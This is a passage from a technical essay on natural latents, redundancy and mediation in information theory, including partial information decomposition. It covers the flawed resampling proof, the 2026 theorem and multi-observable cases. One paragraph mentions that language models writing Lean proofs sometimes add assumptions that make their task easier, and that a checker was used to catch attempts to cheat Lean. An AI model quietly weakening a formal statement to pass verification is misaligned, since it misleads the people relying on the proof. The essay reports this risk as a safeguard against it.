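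3. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. Three short steps, each contributing an error of at most ε, connect the two distributions of interest. The distance is at most three times as long as one step, so the error is at most nine times as large.

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that step 2 does not follow from step 1. The Hellinger approximation is accurate only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Revealing Λ less often multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. If one probability is 100 times the other, the relative entropy is about 2.2 times the approximation, however small both probabilities are, and that multiple grows without limit as the ratio increases.

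Gillen and Harwood also had a distribution for which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and dismissed them as rounding errors, as Gillen and Harwood did at first. High-precision arithmetic confirmed the violations, and stronger examples soon showed that no constant could replace 9.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let X1 be 1 with a small probability q. When X1 is 1, X2 is a fair bit, and otherwise X2 is 0. Take Λ = X2, whose only error is I(Λ;X2|X1) = q bits. The resampled latent Λ′ is a fresh fair coin when X1 is 1, and 0 otherwise. Now suppose X2 is 0, so that X1 is almost certainly 0 as well. If Λ′ then comes up 1, it reveals that X1 was 1 after all, which is a very surprising piece of news. For small q, the new error is about

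(q/4) × (log2(1/q) + 1.44) bits.

This is 2.9 times the original error when q is one in a thousand and 10.3 times when q is one in a trillion, and the multiple keeps growing as q shrinks. The 2025 claim assumed that every combination of values is possible, but giving the example's impossible combinations a small enough probability barely changes these figures. The example is not a counterexample to the conjecture itself, since Λ was already a function of the observables before the resampling.

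The rest of the proof has a separate problem. It took a latent made from X1 with private noise, improved it until no error could fall without another rising, and then merged its values until it was a function of X1. The merging was supposed to raise none of the errors. But in the noisy binary pair with p = 0.1, the flipped copy of X1 that the information bottleneck selects at β = 2 has a redundancy error of 0.289 bits and a mediation error of 0.124 bits. The only functions of X1 are a constant and X1 itself, and each is worse than the flipped copy on at least one of these errors.

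The flaw does not affect Wentworth and Lorell's published theorems, because they assume deterministic conditions and never use resampling. It did remove the assurance that those conditions also cover the noisy cases. At the end of October, Lorell proved that resampling approximately conserves all three conditions if one measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is bounded, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works without an approximation. However, the translation guarantee uses entropies, and Lorell was unsure whether to change the theory's measure of error.

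### How well the simplest functions do

A constant or a copy of one observable is always available as a replacement. A constant has a total deterministic error of I(X1;X2), all from mediation. A copy of X1 has a total of H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has a total of H(X2|X1). Harwood also notes in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that no function of the observables can have redundancy errors above H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2). Once X1 is known, only X2 is still uncertain, so a function of the two cannot be more uncertain than X2. A function of the observables therefore cannot have the unlimited deterministic error that a coin's bias has.

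*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* compares these functions with the best noisy latents Gillen and Harwood could find. For the noisy binary pair, the best one they found is a bit that usually matches the observables when they agree and is a fair coin flip when they differ. They proved only that it is a local optimum, though they expect it to be the global one. The table gives total errors in bits for latents of this form.

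| Flip probability p | Constant | Copy of X1 | Best noisy latent | Best function ÷ best noisy latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.269 | 1.75 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

Noise helps most where the constant and the copy are equally bad. It doesn't seem to help from p = 0.25 upwards. Gillen and Harwood also searched pairs of variables with three values each, and the largest ratio they trusted was about 1.79. Larger tables were harder to search because the optimizer kept getting stuck in local optima.

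They hoped to turn this pattern into a proof by showing that the total stochastic error is always at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). A reader disproved this with a counterexample, whose simplest case is the shared bit with private noise. In that case, all three quantities are 1 bit, but S has no error of any kind. A general proof therefore needs functions that fit the structure of each distribution, as S does.

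### The 2026 theorem

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof. The theorem says that there is a universal constant C such that, for any observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of X1 and X2 satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ. The observables can have any number of values, and C does not depend on that number.

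Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first version had C = 1771. Other contributors, also using language models, lowered this to 698 and then to 96. Lorell's numerical experiments suggested a true value near 1.84, close to the worst ratio that Gillen and Harwood had found, but another contributor has since reported a lower bound of 1.948. If that is right, the numerical searches did not find the worst distributions. Lorell hopes for a constant between 2 and 5.

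A machine-checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the intended one, and language models sometimes add assumptions that make their task easier. Here, someone else had formalized the conjecture by hand before the announcement. A little extra code connected Lorell's proof to that version, and the combination passed a checker designed to catch attempts to cheat Lean. This is good evidence that the theorem is true as stated.

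It does little to explain *why* the theorem is true. Lorell published no proof in prose and described the argument as unfit for human readers. The theorem also doesn't give a method for building Γ. For small tables, we can try every way of grouping the possible outcomes. There are 15 groupings for the noisy binary pair, but about 10 billion for a 4-by-4 table in which all 16 outcomes are possible.

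### What Alice gains, and when

Suppose Alice's latent Λ has a total stochastic error of s. By the theorem, there is a function Γ of the observables with a total deterministic error of at most Cs. If Bob's latent is an exact mediator, it determines Γ to within Cs bits, regardless of how his latent depends on Alice's.

Γ is also a true replacement for Λ rather than just some other latent with small errors. Λ is an approximate mediator and Γ an approximate redund, so H(Γ|Λ) is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the redundancy errors of Γ. In the other direction, Γ is an approximate mediator. It is a function of the observables, so the independence assumption in the stochastic theorem holds automatically. What Λ still reveals about the observables once Γ is known, I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ), is therefore at most the mediation error of Γ plus the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ. Adding the two bounds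 gives

H(Γ|Λ) + I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ) ≤ (C + 1)s.

If Cs is small, Alice discards almost nothing except noise.

The size of C decides whether any of this is useful. A constant already has a total deterministic error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem adds nothing unless

s < I(X1;X2)/C.

For the noisy binary pair at p = 0.1, a constant function has a total error of 0.531 bits. With C = 96, the theorem's bound is lower than this only if there is a latent with a total stochastic error below 0.0055 bits. The best known latent has an error of 0.269 bits, which gives a bound of 26 bits.

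The bound is also uninformative for Carol's coin. A good noisy latent for her two batches is the number of heads in a third batch of the same size, which has errors of about 0.21 bits each, or 0.62 bits in total. Multiplying by 96 gives a bound of about 60 bits, but two batches of 1,000 flips have only 3.9 bits of mutual information. The mutual information grows by half a bit each time the batches double in size, so the bound would become informative at around 10^37 flips per batch. If C were 5 instead of 96, the bound would be 3.1 bits, which is informative for batches of 1,000.

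For now, the theorem matters mainly for what it implies as errors become small. If the total stochastic errors shrink to zero along a sequence of pairs and latents, then there are functions of the observables whose total deterministic errors also shrink to zero, each at most 96 times the corresponding stochastic error.

### Why the errors have to be added together

The theorem allows one kind of error in Γ to be larger if another is smaller. One contributor wanted a stricter version, in which Γ explains at least as much of the dependence as Λ does and has deterministic redundancy errors at most a constant times the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ. The noisy binary pair with p = 0.1 is a counterexample to this version.

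Let Λ reveal X1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise show a blank. Λ leaves 95 per cent of the dependence unexplained, so its mediation error is 0.95 × 0.531 = 0.504 bits. Its only nonzero redundancy error is 0.05 × 0.469 = 0.023 bits.

A constant leaves 0.531 bits unexplained, slightly more than Λ does, so the strict version rules it out. The four outcomes form a ring, (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0), in which each neighbouring pair shares a value of X1 or of X2. If Γ separates two neighbours, someone who knows the value they share is still unsure of Γ, which adds half of h(0.1), or 0.234 bits, of uncertainty. Dividing a ring takes at least two cuts, so any function that isn't constant leaves at least 0.469 bits of this uncertainty in total, which is exactly what X1 leaves.

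Every permitted function therefore has at least 20 times the redundancy error of Λ. If Λ reveals X1 with probability 0.001 instead, the factor is 1,000, so no constant factor can bound the increase in general. This happens because a noisy latent can choose at random between an informative variable and an uninformative one, with any probability, while there are only a few distinct functions of two bits.

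The failure disappears if Γ is allowed 0.027 bits more mediation error than Λ, because the constant then qualifies and has no redundancy error. The example does not contradict the summed theorem, since the constant's total error is 0.531 bits, close to the 0.528 bits for Λ. It also does not rule out a version in which the mediation error of Γ may be a constant multiple of that of Λ.

A related open question is whether the same constant works for every w when the mediation error counts w times as much as the redundancy errors. The proved theorem implies such a bound only with a constant of C times the larger of w and 1/w, which grows as the weights become more unequal.

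The contributor who proposed the strict version has also extended the summed theorem to any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the Lean proof. The first proof turned out to cover only latents that are recoverable when any single observable is missing, which is weaker than the contributor had intended. A later version also covers latents that every observable determines on its own, and all the cases in between.

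## More than two observables

The many-observable version of the deterministic theorem had to distinguish between latents that every observable determines on its own and latents that the remaining observables still determine when any one is removed. These conditions are the same with two observables. With three or more, what Alice and Bob must share can differ greatly depending on which condition is used.

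### Strong and weak redundancy

Let X be the full list of observables X1, …, Xn, and let X−i be the list without Xi. A mediator must now make all n observables mutually independent, not just pairwise independent. A latent is a *strong redund* if each observable alone determines it, and a *weak redund* if each list X−i determines it.

Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy in the strong sense, but one of their examples, estimating a die's bias from 1,000 rolls, satisfies only the weak condition. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate, but a single roll gives hardly any information about the bias.

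A mediator determines every strong redund, because we can pick any two observables and apply the two-observable theorem to them. We can pick the pair with the smallest errors, so extra observables never make the error bound worse.

A mediator also determines every weak redund. Given a value of the mediator, the observables are independent, so any combination of the values they can still take is possible. We can therefore move between any two possible outcomes by changing one observable at a time. Changing Xi leaves X−i unchanged, so it cannot change a weak redund, which has the same value for all these outcomes.

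Both arguments need at least two observables. If X1 is the only observable, a constant counts as a mediator because there is no dependence to explain, but a constant does not determine X1. The same problem arises if a latent can be recovered from several groups of observables but one observable belongs to all of them. With three observables, for example, X2 can be recovered from (X1, X2) and from (X2, X3), but a mediator need not determine it. If no observable belongs to every group, the latent is a weak redund and the theorem applies.

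Weak redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee, by the same argument as for two observables. Bob could use any list X−i as his mediator, because fixing it leaves only one observable uncertain. The guaranteed latents for n observables are therefore exactly the weak redunds.

We can find the largest weak redund by drawing a dot for each possible outcome and joining two dots when their outcomes differ in only one observable. It is the label of the connected component that contains the outcome, and every other weak redund is a function of it. We call it the *weak common part*, W. For two observables, W is the Gács–Körner common part.

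### The parity triple

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let X3 = X1⊕X2. The four possible outcomes, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely.

Any two of these bits are independent, so there is no pairwise dependence to explain. A strong redund would have to be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. Since X1 and X2 are independent, only a constant can be both, so K is zero for the triple.

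But any two of the bits determine the third, so the full 2-bit state is a weak redund. It is also trivially a mediator, because it leaves nothing uncertain. It is therefore an exact *weak natural latent*, meaning a mediator that is also a weak redund.

Every mediator must determine it, and the proof for this triple is short. Given a mediator, X1 is independent of the pair (X2, X3). That pair determines X1, so X1 can have only one value given the mediator. The same argument applies to X2 and X3.

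Alice and Bob must therefore share 2 bits if both explain the triple, although no single observable has more than 1 bit of entropy. If they explained only pairs of these observables, both could use constants and would not have to share anything.

The gap grows with longer lists. In *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, Austin (2018) considers n numbers that are random except that they must sum to zero in modular arithmetic. For example, if ten random bits must contain an even number of ones, any nine are independent, but every mediator must determine all ten, which takes 9 bits.

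If the third bit is noisy, the exact guarantees no longer hold, but approximate ones do. Suppose X3 is flipped 1 per cent of the time. All eight outcomes are then possible, so the graph is connected and W is constant. The pair (X1, X2) is still an exact mediator, and we can recover it with an error of 0.081 bits if either X1 or X2 is missing. The approximate theorem below implies that any exact mediator determines the pair to within 0.162 bits.

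### Total correlation and dual total correlation

Mutual information has more than one extension to n variables. *Total correlation* adds up the separate entropies and subtracts the joint entropy:

TC(X) = Σ H(Xi) − H(X).

*Dual total correlation* starts from the joint entropy and subtracts whatever is private to a single observable:

D(X) = H(X) − Σ H(Xi|X−i).

Austin credits total correlation to Watanabe and dual total correlation to Han. Both equal I(X1;X2) when n = 2, and both are zero exactly when the observables are independent.

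For the parity triple, TC is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and D is 2 bits because any two of the bits determine the third. For three copies of one fair bit, TC is 2 bits and D is 1 bit. In both cases D equals the entropy of the weak natural latent.

The reason is an identity for the weak redundancy errors. In the stochastic version, the error for Xi is I(Λ;Xi|X−i), the information that Xi adds about the latent when we already know all the other observables. To find the sum of these errors, we write out D(X) and the same quantity given Λ, and subtract:

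D(X) − D(X|Λ) = H(X) − H(X|Λ) − Σ [H(Xi|X−i) − H(Xi|X−i,Λ)].

The first difference on the right is I(X;Λ), and each bracket is one redundancy error. Rearranging gives

Σ I(Λ;Xi|X−i) = I(X;Λ) − D(X) + D(X|Λ).

For two observables, this is the identity behind the trade-off between mediation and redundancy errors. It also follows from two identities that Austin proves for D.

If Λ is an exact mediator, D(X|Λ) is zero and the total redundancy error is I(X;Λ) − D(X). An exact mediator therefore carries at least D(X) bits about the observables. Its stochastic redundancy error is zero if and only if it carries exactly D(X) bits.

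In that case W is an exact weak natural latent. By the same reasoning as for the double Markov property, Λ provides no information about the observables beyond what W provides. Λ also determines W, so the observables must be independent given W. The test for an exact weak natural latent is still independence within each component, but now the components are those of the new graph.

Dual total correlation is also the right measure of mediation error in the approximate theorem for weak redunds. For any latent Λ and any weak redund Λ′,

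H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ D(X|Λ) + Σ H(Λ′|X−i).

The proof uses another formula for D from Austin's paper. If we reveal the observables one at a time, D is the sum of the information each one shares with those still hidden, given those already revealed.

1. By the chain rule, H(Λ′|Λ) is the sum of the terms I(Λ′;Xi|Λ, earlier observables), plus H(Λ′|Λ,X).
2. Each term is at most I(Xi; later observables|Λ, earlier observables) + I(Λ′;Xi|Λ,X−i).
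3. The first parts add up to D(X|Λ). Each second part is at most H(Λ′|X−i), and for the last observable this still holds after adding the leftover H(Λ′|Λ,X).

Total correlation could not replace D in this bound. Given a constant latent, the parity triple has a total correlation of 1 bit, and the full state has no redundancy error, so the bound would be 1 bit. But the constant leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the state, which is exactly what the bound with D gives.

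### K and C for many observables

Both measures of common information extend directly to n observables. K(X1;…;Xn) is the entropy of the most informative strong redund, and C(X1;…;Xn) is the least information that any exact mediator carries about all the observables. Liu, Xu and Chen (2010) proved in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* that both of Wyner's interpretations of C also hold with n machines or n receivers in place of two.

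Adding an observable can only lower K or leave it unchanged, because a strong redund must then satisfy one more condition. According to dit, K is also never more than the smallest mutual information between any two of the observables. C can only rise or stay the same, because a mediator must account for more dependence.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three independent variables, each of which appears in two of three observables. If the variables are fair bits Q, R and S, the observables are X1 = (Q, R), X2 = (R, S) and X3 = (S, Q). Each pair of observables shares one bit, but no bit is common to all three, so K is zero. C is 3 bits. Liu and colleagues find it surprising that "common" information can grow in this way and suggest that the name may no longer fit.

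The result is less surprising for Alice and Bob. Each bit appears in two observables, so it can be recovered even if any one observable is dropped, and (Q, R, S) is an exact weak natural latent. Anyone who explains all three observables must have all 3 bits.

Setting Λ = W in the identity gives D(X|W) = D(X) − H(W), so H(W) ≤ D(X). Together with the lower bound on mediators, this gives

H(W) ≤ D(X) ≤ C(X1;…;Xn),

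which generalizes K ≤ I ≤ C. If either inequality is an equality, both are, and this happens exactly when a weak natural latent exists. The table gives values in bits for four triples. The noisy copies in the last row are of one hidden fair bit, each flipped with probability 0.053, so any two of them form the noisy binary pair with p = 0.1.

| Three observables | K | H(W) | TC | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
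| Copies of one fair bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity triple | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three bits, each in two observables | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Noisy copies of a hidden bit | 0 | 0 | 1.152 | 0.712 | 0.953 |

The noisy copies have no exact weak natural latent, but they get closer to having one as the number of copies grows. Liu and colleagues proved that the hidden bit achieves C for any number of copies, and that C rises towards 1 bit with more copies. C is 0.873 bits for two copies and 0.953 bits for three.

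As the number of copies grows, the hidden bit becomes much easier to recover from all but one of them. The remaining uncertainty about the bit is 0.298 bits with two copies, 0.127 bits with three, and about 0.0001 bits with eleven. Any exact mediator for eleven copies therefore determines the hidden bit to within about 0.0013 bits, even though each copy is no more reliable than before and K is still zero. Noise averages out under weak redundancy because the remaining copies are used together, but not under strong redundancy, where each copy is used alone.

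The gap C − D is the smallest total stochastic redundancy error that an exact mediator can have. Li and El Gamal (2016) show in *Distributed Simulation of Continuous Random Variables* that this gap is at most n² log e + 9n log n for n continuous observables whose joint density is log-concave, however strongly the observables depend on one another. All Gaussian densities are log-concave. The bound is loose, since for two observables it is 23.8 bits, while the gap for a Gaussian pair is never more than 1 bit.

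### Does a small D guarantee an approximate mediator?

A mediator with k values carries at most log2 k bits, so D cannot exceed log2 k. A mediator for the parity triple, for example, needs at least four values. Austin asked whether, conversely, a small D means that some simple latent nearly explains the observables.

His theorem measures the distance between two distributions by the average fraction of the observables that one would have to change to turn draws from one into draws from the other. If D(X) is at most δ³n for some small δ, then there is a latent that carries at most D(X) bits about the observables, and given the latent, they are on average within a distance of 2δ of being independent. The joint distribution is therefore a mixture of distributions that are mostly close to products.

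The proof builds the mixture from a few of the observables themselves:

1. Reveal the observables one at a time in random order. D is then the sum over the n steps of the average information that the next observable shares with the others still hidden.
2. Fewer than D/δ² of these steps can contribute more than δ² bits. So after revealing at most D/δ² observables, we reach a step that contributes no more than this.
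3. The next observable is equally likely to be any of the hidden ones. On average, then, a hidden observable shares at most δ² bits with all the other hidden ones together.
4. This limits the remaining total correlation to δ² bits per hidden observable. An inequality of Katalin Marton's converts a small total correlation into a small distance from independence.

For example, 10,000 noisy copies of the hidden bit have a total correlation of about 7,018 bits, but D is about 1 bit. With δ = 0.1, revealing at most 100 copies reduces the total correlation to at most 100 bits.

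When each observable has at most k values, a variant of the theorem bounds the number of terms in the mixture by k^(D/δ²), which is 2^100 here. This is far fewer than the 2^10,000 possible outcomes, but the mixture given by the hidden bit has only two terms.

So approximate mediators exist whenever D is small compared with the number of observables, and an agent can make them from a small sample of what it sees. But "approximate" is a weak requirement here. Suppose that 10,000 fair bits are independent except that ten of them always contain an even number of ones. D is 9 bits and the total correlation is 1 bit. Flipping one of the ten bits half the time would make all the bits independent, so a constant latent satisfies the theorem. But a constant carries no information about the ten bits, all of which an exact mediator must determine.

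Austin's modular example also shows why the theorem does not produce approximate natural latents. The theorem's latent carries at most D(X) bits, so by the identity its total redundancy error is at most D(X|Λ). The latent would be an approximate weak natural latent if D(X|Λ) were also small, but the theorem only makes the remaining distributions close to products, and the example shows that a distribution can be very close to a product and still have a large D. Austin leaves open whether some finer measure of closeness would give a complete description.

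### Why grouping helps

The bound for weak redunds adds up n redundancy errors, so it can be useless even when each error is tiny. Wentworth and Lorell point this out for their 1,000 die rolls and suggest treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables instead. They expect this to give much better bounds but do not calculate them.

In a simplified version, we record only whether each roll is even and start with a uniform prior over the probability of an even roll. Let Λ′ be 1 if more than 500 of the 1,000 rolls are even, and 0 otherwise. If one roll is missing, Λ′ is uncertain only when exactly 500 of the other 999 are even. This happens with probability 1 in 1,000, and the missing roll then determines Λ′, so each redundancy error is 0.001 bits. The table gives approximate values in bits for this division and two coarser ones.

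| Observables | Error when one is missing | Sum of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single rolls | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Ten groups of 100 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Two groups of 500 | 0.041 | 0.08 |

The probability of an even roll is an exact mediator under all three divisions, so the last column bounds the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once this probability is known. With single rolls, the bound is 1 bit, which is uninformative because Λ′ has only 1 bit of entropy. With two halves, the bound is 0.08 bits, and the true value is about 0.04 bits.

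Grouping observables can increase an exact mediator's total stochastic redundancy error, I(X;Λ) − D(X). Austin's "clumping" rule implies that D falls or stays the same when we merge observables into groups, because dependence inside a group no longer counts. The mediator carries the same information as before, so the error rises or stays the same. When the mediator is the probability of an even roll, the total error is about 0.72 bits with single rolls and about 1 bit with the rolls grouped into two halves.

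Merging can also remove guarantees. If Alice and Bob treat X2 and X3 of the parity triple as one observable, D falls from 2 bits to 1, and X1 becomes an exact natural latent. Bob can then explain everything with X1 alone, so Alice can no longer count on him to know X2. How finely the two agents divide the world into observables therefore affects both what they must share and how good the bounds are.

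### CorEx: searching for mediators in data

None of this gives a practical way to find a mediator among thousands of observables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, introduced a method called CorEx that searches for one directly. It looks for a latent Y, computed from the observables with some randomness allowed, that removes as much total correlation as possible:

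TC(X) − TC(X|Y) = Σ I(Xi;Y) − I(X;Y).

The objective reaches its maximum, TC(X), exactly when Y is a mediator. The user fixes the number of values Y can take, which keeps Y from copying the data.

Real data usually have several sources of dependence, so CorEx learns several latents at once and divides the observables among them. It starts from random assignments and alternates between two updates. One recalculates each latent from its relationship with each observable separately, and the other moves each observable towards the latent it shares the most information with. Neither update needs the full joint distribution, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of observables. The search may stop at a local optimum. Running the method again on the learned latents produces a hierarchy.

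Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested CorEx on a personality survey in which about 10,000 people rated fifty statements. Psychologists had designed the statements to measure five traits, and CorEx sorted the statements into exactly the same five groups. None of the standard clustering methods in the comparison did so, although the researchers told those methods how many groups to find. On genetic data from 952 people, some of the learned latents closely matched gender and geographic ancestry. *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) reports that latents learned from monthly stock returns corresponded to industry sectors.

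The objective rewards mediation but does not separately penalize redundancy errors. X1, X2 and Wyner's hidden bit all receive the top score of 0.531 bits for the noisy binary pair, so two agents who both maximized the objective could choose different latents. An agent who wants a latent that others must also have would need to check redundancy too, for example by hiding one survey answer at a time and measuring how much less certain each trait becomes.

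## Redundancy in partial information decomposition

Unlike CorEx, which starts from mediation, partial information decomposition (PID) starts from redundancy, the amount of information about a chosen target that several variables have in common. Researchers have proposed many measures of redundancy, and some can be positive even when the variables are independent of each other.

### Sources, a target and four parts

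Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, consider two *sources*, X1 and X2, and a *target*, T. For example, T could be a stimulus and the sources the responses of two neurons. They split the information that the sources give about T into four parts:

- *redundant* information, R, which each source provides on its own
- *unique* information, U1, which only X1 provides
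- unique information, U2, which only X2 provides
- *synergistic* information, S, which is available only from both sources together.

All the information is redundant when both sources are copies of the target, and all of it is synergistic when the target is the exclusive-or of two independent bits.

The parts must add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

I(X1;T) = R + U1

I(X2;T) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;T) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

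There are three equations and four unknowns, so defining any one part fixes the others. Mutual information determines only the difference R − S, which equals I(X1;T) + I(X2;T) − I(X1,X2;T). Neuroscientists had used this difference to detect redundancy and synergy, but it is zero when a system has equal amounts of both.

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, looks at each value of the target separately. The *specific information* that X1 gives about the value t is

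I(T=t;X1) = Σ p(x1|t) log2(p(t|x1)/p(t)).

Its average over t is I(X1;T). I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' specific informations for each t, then averages these minimums.

One of their examples has the same distribution as the low block of the 4-by-4 table, with three equally likely outcomes and the outcome itself as the target. Each source gives 0.918 bits about the target. I_min assigns 0.585 bits to redundancy because either source alone can narrow the three possibilities to two. The two unique parts and the synergy are each one third of a bit.

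With more than two sources, groups of sources can also share information. For example, X1 alone might provide the same information as X2 and X3 together. Williams and Beer label this shared information {1}{23}. A label lists the groups that each provide the information, omitting any group that contains another listed group. There are 18 labels for three sources and more than 5 × 10^22 for eight.

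These labels form the *redundancy lattice*. For example, {1}{2} is below {1}{23} because X1 shares with the pair (X2, X3) everything it shares with X2. The redundancy at a label includes everything at the labels below it. The new information at each label, called an *atom*, is the redundancy there minus all the atoms below it.

Williams and Beer require a redundancy measure to satisfy three axioms:

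- The order of the groups does not matter.
- The redundancy of a single group is its mutual information with the target.
- Adding a group never increases redundancy, and makes no difference if the new group contains one already listed.

Many researchers also want *local positivity*, which means that no atom is negative. I_min has this property for any number of sources.

### An amount of information and a variable

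PID redundancy is an amount of information about a target, measured in bits, while a redund is a variable that each observable determines. A redund needs no target, and its definition treats all the observables alike. Williams and Beer point out that swapping a source with the target in PID usually changes the result.

A redund Λ provides information I(Λ;T) about any chosen target T. The Gács–Körner common part G determines every exact redund, so I(G;T) is the most information about T that an exact redund can provide. I_min is at least I(G;T), because each source determines G and therefore provides at least as much specific information about each value of T as G does.

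We can also use the lattice to classify redunds. With three observables, a strong redund is a variable that every group in the label {1}{2}{3} determines, and a weak redund is one that every group in {12}{13}{23} determines. For each label, we can find the most informative variable that all its groups determine, again without a target.

A redundancy measure can be useful without identifying such a variable. But the question for Alice and Bob is whether the variable exists, because neither agent can learn how to recover the other's latent just from the number of bits they share.

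### The AND of two independent bits

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let T be 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. T has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, T must be 0, and if X1 is 1, T is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so knowing X1 leaves an average of 0.5 bits of entropy in T. X1 therefore gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about T, and so does X2.

The two sources give the same specific information about each value of T, so I_min counts all 0.311 bits as redundant. This leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. But the sources are independent, so their only redund is a constant.

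In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) defend a positive answer. When both sources are 0, either one is enough to deduce that T is 0. The sources are also equally useful for any decision whose reward depends on T, since T has the same probabilities given X1 as given X2. It therefore seems reasonable that neither has unique information.

Other measures give different results. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) uses the difference R − S and concludes that independent sources cannot be redundant about any target. Here the difference is −0.189 bits. Unlike I_min, this measure also has a causal meaning, because a positive value implies that some of the sources have a common ancestor in any causal model where the target depends only on the sources.

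If Alice and Bob explain only the two sources, both can use constants and share nothing. If T is a third observable, they must share T itself, which is 0.811 bits. T can be computed from X1 and X2, and it can be read directly when either source is missing, so it is a weak redund and every mediator determines it. Neither case gives 0.311 bits, because that figure measures how similarly the sources predict T.

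### A target that copies the sources

Suppose instead that T is the pair (X1, X2), where X1 and X2 are still independent fair bits. Each source gives 1 bit about every value of T, so I_min is 1 bit. Harder, Salge and Polani objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that this treats equal amounts of information as the same information, although each source reveals a different half of the target.

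The *identity axiom* requires the redundancy between X1 and X2 about a copy of the pair (X1, X2) to equal their mutual information, I(X1;X2), which is zero when they are independent. I_min violates this axiom because it equals 1 bit for any two copied fair bits, whether they are independent, partly correlated or identical.

The identity axiom is still controversial. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the axiom describes one special case and does not extend any basic property of mutual information. It also cites an argument from *Shared Information* (2012) that the axiom need not hold if redundancy means knowledge that several agents share.

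The *shared exclusions* measure is based on this idea. Suppose both bits are 0. The observer of X1 and the observer of X2 both know that "X1 = 0 or X2 = 0" is true. This rules out one of the four possible values of the target, which gives log2(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of information. The same calculation applies to the other three outcomes.

These 0.415 bits do not come from a redund either. Each observer can deduce the shared statement, but would need the values of both bits to identify which statement they share. From X1 = 0 alone, an observer can deduce both "X1 = 0 or X2 = 0" and "X1 = 0 or X2 = 1", but cannot tell which one the other observer also knows.

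### Measures built on variables and channels

In *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness*, Griffith, Chong and colleagues (2013) built a measure directly on the Gács–Körner common part, G. It defines redundancy as I(G;T), where T is the target, so the information it counts is always contained in a variable that each source determines on its own. Griffith and colleagues called the measure imperfect, although it was the first to satisfy *target monotonicity*, meaning that adding detail to the target never reduces redundancy.

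*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2015) shows that the measure is degenerate for most non-trivial distributions. This is unsurprising, because noise easily reduces K to zero. Wyner's common information is no better a measure of redundancy, because it can increase when another source is added.

The BROJA measure, named after the initials of the five researchers who introduced it in 2014, compares the sources as channels from the target. It holds the joint distribution of each source with T fixed and lets the dependence between the sources vary. The unique information of X1 is the smallest value I(T;X1|X2) can take under these conditions, and redundancy is the rest of I(X1;T).

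For the AND target, the smallest value is zero, because X1 and X2 can be made always equal without changing the joint distribution of either one with T. The redundancy is therefore 0.311 bits. A redund carries these bits in this constructed distribution, but the real sources are equal only half the time.

BROJA redundancy is at least I(G;T). It is the maximum of I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|T) over the distributions that satisfy the constraints. One of these is the distribution in which the sources are independent given T and G, and for it the difference is at least H(G) − H(G|T) = I(G;T).

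Artemy Kolchinsky's 2022 measure also compares channels. It defines redundancy as the largest possible I(Q;T) over variables Q that meet a condition on both sources. An observer of X1 and an observer of X2, each using only their own source and private noise, must both be able to produce a variable with the same joint distribution with T as Q has. The two variables they produce need not be equal. For the AND target, X1 itself is the best choice of Q, which again gives 0.311 bits.

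This condition becomes much stricter when the target is the copied pair, because both observers must produce the right distribution of Q for every value of (X1, X2). Q therefore has no stochastic redundancy error, and the double Markov property limits its information to K bits. So Kolchinsky's measure equals K for a copied pair, even though it can exceed I(G;T) for coarser targets.

*Extractable shared information*, which Rauh and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead takes the largest value of an existing measure over all functions of the target. This guarantees target monotonicity. If the existing measure is BROJA and the target is a copy of two independent bits, the best function is their sum. Both bits give the same statistical information about the sum, so the result is 0.5 bits. The sum is extracted from the target, and neither source determines it.

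*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) describes a redundancy measure that uses an auxiliary variable computed from all the sources together. Redundancy is the largest co-information (the signed overlap of several variables) between the sources, the target and any such auxiliary variable. The measure satisfies the identity axiom, but the auxiliary variable that gives the maximum can change abruptly when the probabilities change slightly. When the target is the AND of two sources, this variable is their OR, which neither source determines alone.

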